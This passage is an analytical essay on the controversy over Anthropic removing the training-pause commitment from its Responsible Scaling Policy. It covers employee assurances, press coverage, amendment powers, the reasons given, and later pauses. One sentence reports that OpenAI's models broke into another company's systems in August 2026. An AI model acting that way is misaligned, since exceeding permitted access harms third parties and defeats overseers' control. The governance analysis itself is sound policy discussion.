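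Hubinger also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force Anthropic to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026, the market's probability was about 0%.

### What employees said in private

Habryka has given the most direct account of a stronger promise. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Habryka had been questioning them because he believed Anthropic had broken an earlier understanding not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. By his account, many of them denied that the company had broken any such promise, but said the Responsible Scaling Policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

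Habryka also recalled employees telling him that they aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not. Version 1.0 required ASL-3 security only to make theft significantly expensive for a state, and it had no final definition of ASL-4. If he remembers correctly, some employees were promising more than the company had published.

His account has no names or dates, so it is hard to check. Karnofsky responded that he had seen many such claims but surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what, and that he couldn't recall seeing such promises himself. Habryka agreed that Karnofsky's own statements had been consistent over the years. Ruben Bloom, another critic, remembered employees reassuring him in a similar way, first with a commitment not to push the frontier and later with the policy.

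The best evidence comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0. Thomas wrote that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than the one in version 3.0. He thought this showed "pretty poor judgement" and included himself among those who had acted poorly. His account is more convincing than either side's general impressions because he had little to gain from admitting this.

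Thomas was answering Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, who had asked whether Anthropic had benefited from making the commitments seem firm. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange, which covered four possible benefits:

- Dismissing critics. Thomas expected that this had happened, although he thought Hubinger's reply was a bad example of it.
- Recruiting people worried about safety. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier had played a significantly bigger one.
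- Arguing for voluntary commitments when governments might have considered stricter regulation. Thomas disagreed with this description. He said the intention had been to show that such commitments worked, so that lawmakers could adopt them more easily.
- Attracting investors who cared about safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this plausible but could not confirm it, and Thomas would not discuss fundraising, except to note that one early round came before the policy.

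Recruitment matters most here, because someone who took a job partly on the expectation that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready cannot undo that choice when the company changes its policy. The number of people in this position is unknown. Karnofsky's doubts about the lack of specifics are reasonable, but Thomas's answer suggests that there was at least one.

The timing also counts against Anthropic. Thomas wrote that employees had wide access to early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Karnofsky began pushing for the change the next month. Anthropic then published versions 2.1 and 2.2, which both kept the training pause. A company doesn't have to announce every proposal its staff are debating, and Mowshowitz reported that the board had approved the new policy only "very recently". But people who relied on the pause in 2025 would have wanted to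 know that Karnofsky, who was working on the policy, was trying to remove the pause.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund reach a similar conclusion in GovAI's analysis, which gives their own views rather than the organisation's. They write that Anthropic gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding and did not correct the many people who seem to have understood it that way.

### How the press reported the change

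Most mainstream coverage treated the rewrite as a retreat from a central promise. *The Wall Street Journal*'s headline was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", which Mowshowitz considered oversimplified but not wrong. Billy Perrigo went further in a *TIME* report that Mowshowitz quotes at length, writing that Anthropic was dropping "the central pledge of its flagship safety policy".

*TIME* described the 2023 pledge as a commitment never to train a system unless Anthropic could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. This overstates the pledge, because Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to train a model with only ASL-2 protections until the model triggered a warning test, and no version required a guarantee. Elsewhere in its report, *TIME* more accurately said that the old policy barred Anthropic from training models above a certain level without appropriate safety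 measures.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* similarly described a rule that Anthropic would stop training at a threshold unless it was certain that AI would be safe, but the policy normally let Anthropic continue if its security was adequate.

Other descriptions focused on releasing models. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, Anthropic had removed a commitment "to never release catastrophically harmful AI". That description leaves out the training pause, the clearest duty Anthropic removed.

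These accounts exaggerate what Anthropic had to prove, but they are right about the basic commitment. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, took the policy to mean that if Anthropic believed its models had outstripped its ability to keep them safe, "they would stop building them". Anthropic had summarised the policy in much the same way. GovAI notes that the company used to call it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

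Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that he did not think the company was making "any kind of U-turn". But Karnofsky said the biggest change in version 3.0 was the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause, which is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's statement.

### Whether Anthropic could amend the pause away

The texts allowed Anthropic's board to amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and did not exempt the pause. If Anthropic followed that procedure in February 2026, it did not break the policy by removing the pause. There is no evidence that it failed to follow it.

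Critics object that Anthropic's power to revise the policy did not necessarily extend to the policy's main purpose. One commenter on Karnofsky's announcement had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the link between dangerous capabilities and a pause, which many people saw as the reason for having such a policy. Karnofsky replied that other major projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed to a policy in which only the details could change.

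The critics' best textual evidence is the emergency exception in version 1.0, which covered only an imminent global catastrophe. If the board could remove the pause because of ordinary competition, Anthropic would have had little reason to describe such an extreme case. The exception therefore suggests that Anthropic meant to set a much higher bar for loosening the restrictions than it later applied. According to Mowshowitz, Thomas accepts that people have a right to be angry about this.

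But the exception did not explicitly limit the board's general power to amend the policy, so this argument is about what readers could expect, not what the board was allowed to do. It is also specific to the 2023 text, since the 2024 text had a broader exception for careless competitors.

GovAI concludes from this exception that the commitment had "always been conditional". That is right for the versions from October 2024 onwards, but it overstates how conditional the 2023 version was. A footnote in the same analysis describes the 2023 exception as narrow.

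Anthropic dropped the pause by amending the policy rather than using the 2024 exception, so it did not have to show that the exception's conditions applied. Karnofsky conceded that waiting until Anthropic needed the exception would not obviously have been wrong, although on balance he opposed waiting.

A broader problem is what "commitment" means if the company making it can also cancel it. Habryka argued that Anthropic had never really committed to pausing under any condition, because its leaders could change the condition if they did not want to pause. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic could not revise the policy whenever it liked, because changing it had taken a long time and a lot of effort.

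Both are partly right. The process took about a year, which makes an impulsive change difficult. But it was internal, and nobody outside the company's governance structure could have prevented the change. In the policy, Anthropic promised to follow the published text but did not promise to keep the text the same. It kept that promise in February 2026, which is why Thomas could say that the company abides by its published policies while admitting that people had reason to expect more.

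### How much of the promise was left by 2026

If Anthropic broke its 2023 promise, part of the breach probably dates to October 2024, when the company dropped the automatic stop that was to follow a warning test and the promise to finance a pause.

In his public defence, Hubinger had pointed out that Anthropic was committed to developing conditions that would halt scaling after ASL-3 "by the time ASL-3 is reached". Anthropic dropped that commitment in March 2025, nearly a year before the rewrite that caused the dispute.

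The 2026 change still matters despite the earlier ones. The training pause that remained until then was narrower than the original commitment, but it was explicit.

The 2024 changes were arguably less honest than the 2026 ones, because readers who trusted Anthropic's changelog would have missed the new rules on pausing. In 2026 Anthropic openly explained that it would no longer make certain commitments alone. Mowshowitz considers the 2026 rewrite a breach of trust, but he thanked Anthropic for announcing it in advance and thought this showed more integrity than silently ignoring the old policy later.

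### Whether Anthropic can break a rule that never applied

A company breaks a rule about pausing, in the ordinary sense, if the rule requires a pause and the company continues. There is no confirmed case of Anthropic doing this. The most serious allegation is Habryka's argument about the security of the weights at Anthropic's cloud partners. If he was right, any comparable training before the rewrite breached the text. Whether he was right depends on the unresolved disagreement about who counted as an insider.

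Karnofsky's explanation suggests that the rule was still relevant when Anthropic removed it. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from states by then unless Anthropic paused, possibly for years, or prioritized security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He didn't think slowing down in this way would be good for Anthropic or the world.

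So Anthropic removed the commitment partly because it might soon have had to act on it. Under English and American contract law, if one party announces that it will not perform a contract, the other can usually sue before performance is due. This comparison does not establish a legal wrong, because the policy is not a contract with the public and Anthropic had reserved the power to change it. But it shows why the fact that the trigger was never met is not a complete defence against the charge of breaking a promise.

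Advance notice does make a difference, because people who learned in February that Anthropic would no longer pause could argue for regulation, look for another job or trust the company less. They would have had fewer options if Anthropic had left the promise in its policy and ignored it once a dangerous model existed.

In November, nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, a revised form of AI R&D-5. The definitions differ, so this does not prove that the old policy would have required a pause, but it suggests that Anthropic's leaders were right to expect the problem soon.

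### Whether the change of mind was justified

Several of Anthropic's critics think it broke a promise for a good reason. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed that the company should abandon it, but thought that people should still hold Anthropic accountable for making the promise. He would have liked Anthropic to stop scaling and argue for a general pause, but he didn't think the Responsible Scaling Policy was a good reason to do so, because the company would look as if it had trapped itself with a foolish promise and now wanted to hold back everyone else.

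Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Karnofsky added that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, Anthropic would look deluded and alarmist if it paused alone, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thought that a company in the lead is more credible when it proposes that everyone slow down, just as a winning chess player can credibly offer a draw.

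Williams and Freund of GovAI argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to deal with the collective-action problem. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting unacceptable risk would get the same reaction if Anthropic released the model anyway.

Events later in 2026 somewhat support GovAI's view. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after its models broke into another company's systems, and Anthropic soon disclosed a pause of its own. Nolan reported that the two companies seemed to be competing to appear more attentive to safety. Over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Neither company seems to have suffered the reaction that Karnofsky feared, though both pauses were short and followed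 alarming incidents. A pause of several years, or one based on a danger that outsiders could not see, might have been received very differently.

Karnofsky did not rule out a unilateral pause, and has a private document on the circumstances that might justify one. He objected to committing to one in advance, because so much would depend on the political climate and on whether the evidence of danger could persuade other people. This is a sensible reason for flexibility, but flexibility removes much of the value of a commitment, which is most useful when the people who made it have become reluctant to keep it.

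He and others also argued that the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgment. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to stop work, its staff had a reason to conclude that the model hadn't. Under the new policy, Anthropic can admit to a danger without automatically triggering a pause. The November announcement fits this argument, because Anthropic declared that it had met a very serious threshold when doing so probably did not require it to stop anything. But a warning that requires no action, though easier to give, also does less to protect people.

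Chris Painter of METR raised a related concern in comments to *TIME* that Mowshowitz quotes. A fixed threshold gives a company a definite moment when it must stop and decide. Painter worried that without one, there could be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

GovAI compares three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the commitment and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and relied on the exception for careless competitors, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could have dropped the commitment, explained why and added other measures. Williams and Freund prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company will not follow. They first reacted rather negatively,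 but the new Risk Reports and the published safety goals improved their opinion.

This comparison depends on their assumption that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. If there was a real chance the old commitment would have made the company pause, dropping it was a greater loss. Williams and Freund also identify measures Anthropic could have promised without waiting for its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before the release of highly capable models. The collective-action argument does not explain why the company left these out, since they would have been a fairly small burden. They also thought Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believed no company could solve the problem alone. Amodei's November proposals for legislation partly answer that criticism.

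### What the dispute did to trust in the new commitments

Kaplan told *TIME* that Anthropic was "committed to doing as well or better" than its competitors if they all behaved responsibly. Mowshowitz objected to the word "committed", and he and Habryka thought Anthropic should describe such plans as intentions. Thomas suggested "committed to under this policy", which seems accurate as long as readers understand that the policy can change.

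Some of this distrust is older than the pause dispute. Many people concerned about AI safety believed that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and Mowshowitz compared the rewrite with that earlier belief. He accepted that the company may never have strictly promised this, but thought it knew that people were making major decisions based on that belief and did not correct them. The evidence for the alleged earlier promise is mostly private and weaker than the evidence for the pause language, which Anthropic published.

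Mowshowitz also expected Anthropic to use its competitors' behaviour as an excuse to continue in nearly every case. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

Anthropic has since slowed some of its work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it trains models on, for about a month. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. The summer training pause covered only the higher-risk environments, some of which were still paused at the end of August, and the delay announced in November may not be long enough to count as "extended". But together, the freeze, the pause and the delay make it harder to argue that Anthropic will slow down only if forced.

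These decisions still don't replace the old promise, because nobody could have predicted them from the policy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan after the summer pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic made a similar distinction in its August post, which described its own slowdowns as a series of decisions to put safety before speed and said that coordination across the industry should be "legible and verifiable".
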